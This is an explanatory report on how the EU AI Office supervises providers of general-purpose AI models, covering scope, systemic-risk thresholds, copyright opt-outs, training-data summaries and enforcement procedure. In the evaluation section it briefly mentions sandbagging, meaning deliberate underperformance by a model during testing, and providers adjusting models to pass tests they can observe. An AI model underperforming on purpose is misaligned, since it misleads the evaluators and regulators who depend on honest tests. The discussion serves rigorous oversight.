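# How the European AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose AI models

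## Which models the AI Office supervises, and from what date

The European AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises suppliers of general-purpose AI models, which are large models that can handle many kinds of task and that other firms use to build products. Its powers come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 and has taken effect in stages since. Suppliers of these models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Suppliers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining their suppliers took effect only on 2 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now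 inspect AI models, block market access*).

### The Office and the national authorities

The AI Office is part of the Commission, not a separate agency. Article 3(47) of the Act treats any mention of the Office as a mention of the Commission, so the Office's orders and fines are legally Commission decisions. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts that work to the Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, saw an advantage in central enforcement, because the 27 separate national efforts to enforce the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, have been slow and uneven.

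National authorities supervise most AI systems. A model is the trained network, while a system is a product built around it, with an interface and a use. If a French recruitment firm uses an American company's model to build a tool that sorts job applications, French authorities supervise the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. The AI Board, made up of member state representatives, coordinates the national authorities and gives opinions to the Commission. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, advises the Office and can formally alert it to systemic risks.

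The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved the boundary between the two levels. The Office could already monitor an AI system if the same company had made both the system and its underlying model. The Omnibus made that authority exclusive and extended it to companies in the same corporate group, so the authority applies even when the model and the chatbot come from different subsidiaries. The Omnibus also gave the Office sole authority over AI systems that are, or form part of, a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who made the model.

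The same-provider rule has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI in products under EU product-safety law, AI for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide. They also supervise most organisations that only use a system, since the Office's authority covers users only when they are the provider or belong to its group. A national authority that suspects a breach within the Office's remit can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has four months to say whether it will.

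According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, this wider authority has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until these apply, the Office's work on systems will therefore mostly concern banned practices and transparency rules, such as the marking of AI-generated content.

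The rules for general-purpose models were not delayed. Christoph wrote in May 2026, before the final text was adopted, that the August date for enforcing them was intact. The European Parliament and Council kept that date in the final text. They did not change the August 2025 starting date for the duties, the article on fines, or the transitional rule for older models.

### What a general-purpose model is, and who its provider is

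Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI (GPAI) model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream products. The definition excludes models in research, development or prototyping before their release.

That is hard to check against any particular model, so the Commission added a rule of thumb in July 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, abbreviated FLOP) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training compute is a convenient measure because it combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number. A common approximation is

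C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. One billion parameters is the size at which, under recital 98 of the Act, a model trained on a large amount of data should count as general. For such a model, 10^23 FLOP works out at about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission had consulted on a different value. It settled on 10^23 after deciding that its examples of smaller models, which academic groups and research non-profits had trained purely for research, were not representative of what the Act should cover.

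The criterion is only indicative. The European Commission gives the example of a model trained to transcribe speech using 10^24 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but the model is not a GPAI model if transcription is all it does well. A model below the threshold is still a GPAI model if it turns out to be broadly capable.

The provider is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, for example through a programming interface, as a download or in the provider's own chatbot. A website that only hosts someone else's model is not its provider. A provider can be based anywhere, but one outside the EU must normally appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

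Suppose a developer in California supplies a model to a firm in Singapore, which builds it into an app and sells the app in the EU. The European Commission treats the Californian developer as the model's provider from the moment the app reaches the EU market. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally ruled out use of the model in the EU, the Singaporean firm becomes the provider instead.

Keeping a model in-house is a less reliable way to avoid supervision. Under the guidelines, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. The European Commission went further in an earlier question-and-answer page, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, where it read recital 97 as ruling out the internal-use exemption for models with systemic risk, the most advanced class. Andrš (2026), in *You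 Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warned companies that the Act may cover models they never release. A provider could contest the Commission's reading, because a recital guides the interpretation of a law but creates no duties of its own.

### Systemic risk: notification, rebuttal and designation

Under Article 51, a GPAI model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. This is a hundred times the threshold for being a GPAI model. By the approximation above, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same 17 trillion tokens would reach it. In early 2025, the European Commission estimated that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros. The Commission can adjust the threshold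 as the technology changes.

When calculating a model's total training compute, providers must include fine-tuning and the generation of any non-public synthetic training data, including samples they later discarded. They may leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger model from which they distil a smaller one. A distilled model can therefore be more capable than its own compute suggests and still fall below the 10^25 threshold.

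A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total used in training before the main training run begins. A notification can therefore fall due before the model exists. The estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep counting the computing power it uses, because later training adds to the total.

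When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue under Article 52(2) that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider must prove this on the basis of the model's capabilities, for instance with benchmark results. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason, because it considers that a risk that needs mitigating still exists. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument and end only if it tells the provider that it agrees. If the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again.

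The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification and also considers how far it exceeds the threshold. As the most advanced models improve, providers of models just above 10^25 FLOP should find it easier to argue that their models don't belong in the class, even if the threshold never changes.

The Commission can also apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold by designating it under Article 52(4). It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The criteria include the number of users and the model's access to tools, so a strong distilled model or a very widely used one could be designated. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model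 when its provider fails to notify the Commission that it qualifies. In that case the extra duties apply from the moment the model qualified, whereas an ordinary designation takes effect when the provider is told of it. The Commission has been able to take all these decisions since 2 August 2025, a year before it could impose fines.

### When modifying a model makes a company its provider

The European Commission regards a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. A company that neither knows the original figure nor can estimate it uses a third of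 the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original carries systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it does not.

A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier also takes on the notification and safety duties.

The threshold is high. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach it, and calls the rule mainly forward-looking. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm DLA Piper, points out that fine-tuning with far less compute can change what a model can do. Removing the safeguards from an openly available model, for example, can take little compute. The one-third figure is only an indication, so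 the Commission could still treat such a change as significant, but a company planning a modification has no other number to go by.

### Three dates, and what counts as the same model

Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The duties start in 2025 and enforcement starts in 2026, and which of these three dates matters for a given model depends on when its provider first placed it on the market. For example, a company might release Model A in March 2025, a separately trained Model B in September 2025, and an updated version of Model A in 2026.

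| Release | Provider must comply from | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, March 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| 2026 update, built on Model A's original training run | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| 2026 update, built on a new training run | Day of release | 2 August 2026, or day of release if later |
| Model B, September 2025 | Day of release | 2 August 2026 |

The 2026 update appears twice because its deadline depends on how the company trains it, not on when it is released. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities. Everything the provider does to the model after that, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. An update that adds further training to Model A's base is therefore still Model A, which was first placed on the market in March 2025, so the company has until August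 2027 to comply. If the company instead starts again with a new pre-training run, the result is a new model, even if it is sold under the old name, and the company's duties apply immediately.

The Commission's April 2025 draft allowed a provider's own modification to produce a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts. The final version dropped this, so the compliance date now depends, oddly, on who modifies the model. If an outside company trains Model A further in 2026, using half as much compute as its original training, the company becomes the provider of a new model and has to comply at once, at least for its own changes, whereas Model A's own provider could do the same work and wait until August 2027.

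Providers therefore have some reason to keep building on an older base model, though the advantage ends in 2027 and the compute keeps adding up towards 10^25 floating-point operations. Outsiders often cannot tell which deadline applies, because a product's name and version number do not show which pre-training run it is based on. The Office has to get that information from the provider.

The guidelines set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but they do not bind courts. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and recital 97 refers to modifying or fine-tuning models "into new models" without limiting this to outsiders. The Commission may also amend or withdraw the guidelines. It does not appear to have done so, since the official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI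 models* (2025) still offered the text of 18 July 2025 in May 2026. A July 2026 bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines 18 July 2026, which is most likely an error.

For roughly the first eleven months, Model B's provider had duties but faced no penalties. If providers expected difficulties, the European Commission invited them to tell the Office how and when they would comply. It promised particular consideration for companies releasing their first model with systemic risk. From 2 August 2026, the Commission can fine any provider that is subject to the duties and still does not fully comply.

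The provider of Model A may have trained it years before anyone had to keep the records that the Act now requires. The Commission does not require providers of such models to retrain them or make them "unlearn" material where that is impossible for things done in the past, where some of the information about the training data no longer exists, or where recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. The provider must use its copyright policy and its public summary of the training data to disclose and justify each gap.

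## What providers must document, publish and do about copyright

Article 53 of the AI Act gives every provider of a GPAI model four duties, which differ mainly in who can see the result. Many providers meet them by following the voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

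| What the provider must have | Who receives it | Applies to open-source models? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Annex XI) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Only those with systemic risk |
| Information for building on the model (Annex XII) | Downstream providers | Only those with systemic risk |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Nobody automatically, but the Office can ask for it | Yes |
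| Summary of training content | The public | Yes |

### Documentation for the Office and for downstream providers

The technical documentation goes into the most detail, and the public never sees it. Under Annex XI, the provider must record the model's architecture, number of parameters, licence, release date, compute, training time and energy use. It must also explain its training methods and main design choices, where the training data came from, how it selected and cleaned the data, and how it checked for bias. The provider must keep the documentation up to date but only has to send it to an authority that asks for it.

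Downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on the model, receive a shorter set of information under Annex XII. It covers the tasks the model can perform, the uses its provider allows, the maximum length of its inputs, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and origin of its training data. A firm that builds a recruitment tool, for example, can hardly meet its own duties under the Act without knowing the model's limitations. The list does not include compute and energy figures, and the model's provider may protect its trade secrets.

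The Code's transparency chapter combines the two annexes in a single form, which marks the intended recipient of each item. Signatories keep each version of the form for ten years. They also promise to answer downstream providers' requests for further information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. National authorities that need information from the form ask the AI Office to request it.

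### Representatives and open-source models

A provider outside the EU appoints its authorised representative by written mandate. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the Office's requests. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the Office why. Few companies would want that to happen, so the representative is more than a point of contact. Mätzler, whose firm sells authorised-representative services, infers in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects providers to have appointed a representative. The inference is based on the Office's letters of August 2026.

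Providers of open-source models need no representative and are exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. To qualify for these exemptions, a provider must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it, under a free and open-source licence. Open-source providers still need a copyright policy and a training-data summary, because publishing a model's parameters reveals little about the data used to train it.

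The Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret "free and open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires companies above a certain number of users to seek separate permission. Meta's licences for its Llama models have contained such a user limit, set at 700 million a month, so models released under those terms get no exemption. The Commission also warned that safety measures are harder to apply after an open release, so providers of models with systemic risk may have to assess and reduce the risks beforehand.

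### Copyright and the right to opt out

To train a model, a provider normally copies large numbers of texts and images. Many of them are under copyright, so the provider needs a licence or a legal exception to copy them. Most providers rely on Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining. The directive defines this as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and trends. Legislators wrote that definition before chatbots were common, and lawyers still disagree about whether it covers training generative models.

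The exception does not apply where rightsholders have expressly reserved their rights. For online content, they should do so in a machine-readable way. *Text and data mining for AI training*, a guide by the law firm Hannes Snellman, gives metadata and website terms as examples. The most common tool is robots.txt, a file that a site owner can use to ask crawlers (programs that collect web pages automatically) to stay out of all or part of the site. A photographer whose pictures appear on other people's websites has no control over those sites' robots.txt files. A publisher that adds the file cannot recall copies that crawlers have already made.

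Article 53 requires providers to have a copyright policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs, using state-of-the-art technology. According to recital 106, this applies wherever the training took place, so a company that trains a model in the United States must respect European opt-outs if it wants to offer the model in the EU. But recitals are not legally binding, and copyright law normally applies only within the territory of the jurisdiction that made it.

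Signatories of the Code's copyright chapter put their copyright policy in a single document. They agree not to get around paywalls or other technical barriers when crawling, and to skip sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent commercial infringers. They follow robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable signals. They also take measures to stop their models reproducing protected works in answers, forbid infringing uses in their terms, and name a contact for complaints from rightsholders.

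These promises about crawling cover only crawlers that the signatory runs or that others run for it. They do not cover downloading a ready-made collection of web pages, although copyright law still applies.

Under recital 108, the AI Office monitors whether a provider has a copyright policy and follows it, without checking the training data work by work. It will not decide whether the provider unlawfully copied a particular book, so authors who want compensation have to go to court.

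In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a compromise between requiring a licence for every work and giving rightsholders no control, but thinks it works only if reservations are standardised and machine-readable, so that both sides know when an opt-out is valid. Meta financed the research, though rightsholders also have reason to want such a standard.

### The Szpunar opinion

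The Court of Justice has not yet ruled on whether the exception covers AI training. Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise its judges, addressed the question on 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google*. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news sites, accuses Google of using its articles to train the Gemini models and of reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Like Company's only example is a story about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton.

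Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. He found no evidence that Google had trained its models on the articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He also noted that the press publishers' right at issue protects only against "online use", which in his view does not include training.

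He gave his views on training anyway, for completeness, and they largely favour providers. Szpunar (2026), *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, finds that training involves reproducing protected works, so a provider needs an exception, and concludes that the mining exception generally covers those reproductions. He also found no reason in the "three-step test" to read the exception more narrowly. Under that test, a copyright exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably harm the rightsholder.

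Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that providers need lawful access to content, which rules out obvious pirate sites and shadow libraries. Rijo notes that publishers can still opt out.

Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, would also allow training, but mainly on the ground that it is not reproduction, because a model encodes statistical patterns and does not store protected expression. Bonadio relies on the mining exception only as a fallback. This matters to rightsholders because an opt-out works by removing the exception. If training needed no exception, opting out would not prevent it, though it could still affect the copying done before training.

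Szpunar's reasoning therefore fits the AI Act, which assumes that opt-outs have legal effect. But his opinion does not bind the Court, and he described some of his views on the hypothetical questions as provisional. If the judges follow his advice on admissibility, they will not address training, and providers will have to write their copyright policies without an authoritative answer. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) lists two more Hungarian cases on generative AI and copyright pending before the Court.

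Szpunar was less favourable to Google on chatbot answers. He proposed that a chatbot fetching a news article live may infringe the publisher's right if it bypasses a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's wording so closely that readers no longer need the original.

### What the public summary contains

The European Commission published its template for the training-data summary, the *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty to publish a summary began. The template has three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model and gives the types and approximate amount of training data. The amounts are reported in broad bands, and the middle band for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens. The second part lists the sources of the data, and the third explains how the provider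 respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

How much a provider must disclose about a source depends on what kind of source it is:

| Source | What the provider discloses |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | The name of each dataset |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether it used any, and of what type |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
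| Scraped websites | Crawlers, collection period and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Users' data | The services that it came from |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it, if they are on the market |

Smaller companies need to list only the top 5% of scraped domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The summary covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but not pages that a chatbot only looks up while answering. The articles in Like Company's complaint about chatbot answers would therefore not appear in the summary just because a chatbot had looked them up.

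As the law firm Slaughter and May notes, the provider must publish the summary on its own website and on all the model's public distribution channels, no later than the day the model reaches the EU market. Providers may disclose more than the template requires.

Rightsholders object that the summary is too coarse to help them enforce their rights. If a provider scraped a million domains, it would name 100,000 of them, and the owners of the other 900,000 would not learn from the summary that their sites were scraped. Even a publisher that finds its domain on the list cannot tell which articles the provider scraped.

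Providers reply that their choice of data is one of the main things that set their models apart, and that a full list would help competitors copy it. Recital 107 calls for a summary that is comprehensive but not technically detailed, and that helps copyright holders while protecting trade secrets. The case for secrecy seems stronger for licensing deals and the mix of data than for the names of public websites, whose owners can often see a crawler's visits in their server logs if they know its name.

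Orr (2026) objects in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that a list of sources, however long, leaves out the practices, standards and reasons that shaped the dataset. The technical documentation under Annex XI includes some of this information, but only the authorities can ask for it.

### How many providers have published one

For months, hardly any large provider published a meaningful summary of its training data. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (December 2025) found none for OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series models, all released after the duty took effect. OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their data.

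*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading the summaries. Only four providers had published summaries by March, all of them small or open-source, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026).

That changed as enforcement approached. On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries. By early December, the lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had reached 80, with 46 models still lacking a summary. In August, the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. By December, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek had also published theirs.

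The count of missing summaries is preliminary and may be too high, because a provider can cover several versions with one summary if they count as the same model, and outsiders often cannot tell whether they do. The lab lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as missing a summary although GPT-5.6 Luna has one, but acknowledges that Sol might not need its own if it were built on Luna.

In August the AI Accountability Lab found that none of the published summaries named the websites the provider had crawled, although the template explicitly asks for them. Most providers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which of its dated editions, so nobody could check which pages were in the training data. Mistral did not name its crawler, and site owners need the name to block it. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use certain filters for illegal content, without saying whether it had. Some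 summaries were hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, was on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

By December the AI Accountability Lab had graded 64 of the 80 summaries for transparency and usefulness. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, received an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a C+ and a D+, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got a C and a D+. The grades are the researchers' own and have no legal force, and a public research project like Apertus has less to lose from disclosure than a company with competitors. But the lab describes omissions of information that the template requests from every provider, and the Commission had already allowed for trade secrets in the template.

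### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

Under Article 55, providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the models' development, release or use. They must also report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the models and the hardware they run on against attack. Their technical documentation must include the test results.

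The Act leaves most of the detail to the Code's safety and security chapter. Signatories write a framework that sets out which risks they will accept and what they will do as a model approaches those limits. They must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Before releasing a model, they normally give the Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable.

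The code sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents "without undue delay". A signatory has two days to make an initial report if its model is involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of the model's parameters, and 10 days for a death. It has 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

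Signatories must also decide who inside the company is responsible for these risks. The European Commission's October report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), distinguishes between overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that it works. The report describes the assignment of these roles as an area of the Code that particularly needs clarification, and includes a checklist for it.

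### What signing the Code changes

A provider that signs the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission and the AI Board judged the Code adequate for this purpose in August 2025. Under the Act, only harmonised European standards create a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must treat a provider that follows them as compliant unless they can show otherwise. Signing the Code does not create this presumption. All providers have the same duties whether or not they sign, and a signatory can still be in breach.

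In practice, signatories benefit because the Commission can focus its supervision on whether they keep their commitments, and it may take those commitments into account when setting a fine. Christoph adds that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while other providers can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, as did smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha. No Chinese company was on the Commission's first list. Meta declined in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. According to Christoph, it was still the most prominent company outside the Code in May 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It must therefore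 show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

The Commission suggests that providers outside the Code compare their own measures with the Code's and explain any gaps. Staying out may therefore mean more paperwork than signing, but it lets a provider choose methods that suit it better. According to Mätzler, the Office took the same position in its August letters, expecting providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

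Providers that refuse to sign the Code must still produce the public summary, because that duty and its template are separate from the Code. Meta, which refused to sign, has published summaries for its Muse models. The AI Accountability Lab gave the Muse Spark summary a C and a D+, the same grades it gave most of the summaries from Anthropic, which signed all three chapters.

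## How an investigation runs from first question to fine

Suppose Veldmark, an invented Dutch company with a worldwide turnover of €200 million, released a general-purpose language model in September 2025 and never published a training-data summary. The model is too small to carry systemic risk. Articles 89 to 94 of the AI Act set out how the AI Office can investigate Veldmark, and Article 101 covers fines. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* adds the procedural detail. The Commission consulted on a draft from 12 March to 9 April 2026 and adopted the final text on 20 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation took effect on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers did.

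### What can start a case

The Office can act on its own findings because Article 89 allows it to monitor whether providers comply. A missing summary is easy to notice, since Veldmark should have published it on its website.

A downstream provider using Veldmark's model can also complain. Under *Article 89* (Future of Life Institute), its complaint must give Veldmark's point of contact, describe the facts, identify the provisions concerned and explain why it thinks Veldmark broke them. The European Commission does not accept anonymous complaints but promises to handle all complaints confidentially, according to its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

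That promise matters to a firm whose product would stop working if Veldmark cut it off. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, warned that fear of higher prices, worse access or termination could deter complaints. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, asked for a rule keeping complainants' identities confidential by default. The final regulation protects business secrets and "other confidential information" but does not mention complainants' identities.

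Authors and publishers, who have the most obvious interest in the summary, cannot use this channel unless they are downstream providers themselves. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* is open to the public but covers only AI systems and expressly excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Rightsholders can still write to the Office, but it may not take up the matter. A Veldmark employee can report the company anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer.

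The Scientific Panel would probably play no part in Veldmark's case, because a missing document is not the kind of risk it alerts the Office to. Under *Article 90* of the AI Act, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel must give its reasons, and the Commission must inform the AI Board before using its powers to follow up the alert.

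### From informal talks to a formal request

The Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a provider's practices with the company and ask for clarification. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls them "a first tool of choice" and says it may turn to formal powers where they are not sufficient. The Commission was describing its dealings with providers of the most advanced models, so Veldmark cannot count on the same treatment. Still, asking Veldmark where the summary is would take the Office little effort, and Veldmark could end the matter by publishing one.

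The Act has a similar-sounding step of its own, the "structured dialogue", which the Office may hold before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. BSA, a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted the dialogue to be compulsory before any request for access (BSA, 2026), but the Commission left it optional.

If Veldmark does not answer, the Commission can send a request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission can ask for the documentation that Veldmark must already keep and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to show that it suspects a breach.

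The Commission might ask Veldmark when the model first reached the EU market, which pre-training run it came from and whether a summary exists. Veldmark's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write. A false answer is a separate ground for a fine, so a company that lies about its summary can be fined on more grounds than one that merely forgot to publish it.

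### Evaluating the model

An evaluation is harder to justify. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office must first consult the AI Board, and it can evaluate a model only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance or if it is investigating systemic risks from a model in that class. The Office can confirm that a summary is missing without testing the model. But Veldmark might reply that its model is only good at transcribing speech and is therefore not a GPAI model. If the company's documents did not settle the point, the Office could test what else the model can do.

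The Commission would then have to adopt a decision stating the legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline for giving access, and the fines for refusing. The implementing regulation also requires the Commission to specify the technical means and conditions of access. The Commission can set minimum technical requirements, such as how fast the model must respond, so a provider cannot comply by offering a connection too slow to be useful.

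The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. Besides a programming interface, this may include the source code, the model's weights (its learned parameters), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it.

These powers drew the heaviest criticism in the consultation. BSA argued that anyone who holds a model's weights can retrain and repurpose it, and that regulators elsewhere expect developers to guard the weights closely. It also argued that governments with weaker legal safeguards might demand the same access. It thought controlled testing would be enough, either through an interface or on secure hardware that the developer keeps. CCIA Europe (2026), an association of technology companies, wanted model access to be a last resort.

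Uuk welcomed deep access because tests through an interface can miss dangerous abilities. He cited METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. METR, an independent testing organisation, warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning deliberate underperformance by the model. Uuk said the testers needed the model's internal reasoning, so the example supports access beyond the interface but not necessarily access to the weights.

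The Commission kept the whole list but added that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", after BSA complained that nothing in the draft tied the extent of access to its purpose. This requirement is weaker than the necessity and proportionality test BSA had proposed, but it should protect Veldmark from having to hand over its weights when the Office only wants to find out whether a transcription model can write an essay.

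BSA also pointed out that a provider may have no legal right to let anyone into a cloud company's data centre, and that thousands of unrelated parties may be running an open model. The final text does not limit access to only the infrastructure that the provider owns or controls.

The Commission may order a provider to switch off any logging that could record what the evaluators do. CCIA Europe objected that companies need logs for security, and that providers of models with systemic risk are legally required to protect those models. BSA added that without logs a provider cannot check whether evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose. Uuk supported the power because a provider that can watch the tests can adjust the model to pass them. The March draft, as quoted by PPC Land (2026), would have let the Commission order providers to "disable and remove" logging measures. The final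 version keeps only "disable", and both versions limit the order to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

### Who carries out the tests

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, choosing them through an open call, through a procurement procedure or directly from the Scientific Panel. To judge their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the past 12 months. It must also consider their earlier evaluations for the Commission. CCIA Europe had worried that one expert might test competing companies' models and leak secrets between them, but the final text does not forbid an expert from testing competitors' models.

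Uuk found the draft's criteria weak compared with those of other EU bodies, such as the European Medicines Agency, which checks whether experts have worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. He accepted that a strict rule would leave too few qualified people in a young field, and proposed leniency about experts' past ties until August 2028. He also wanted experts to declare their interests and not to work for providers for a year afterwards. The Commission adopted the declaration but not the one-year wait.

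The regulation also lets providers such as Veldmark submit reasoned objections to an expert, which the draft did not. But the Commission may dismiss the expert on that basis only if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. The regulation does not require the Commission to publish a summary of an evaluation's findings, which Uuk had asked for.

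### Corrective measures and interim orders

Once the Commission has enough information, it can request measures under Article 93 of the AI Act where "necessary and appropriate". For example, it could tell Veldmark to publish its summary by a certain date. It can require the provider of a model with systemic risk to reduce that risk, but only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls all of these requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

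The only condition set for withdrawal is that it be necessary and appropriate. Withdrawing Veldmark's model would be hard to justify while an order to publish the summary might still work. Article 94 also gives providers of GPAI models the procedural rights that businesses have under the EU's market surveillance regulation, including a right to be heard. The Commission must respect these rights before taking such a measure.

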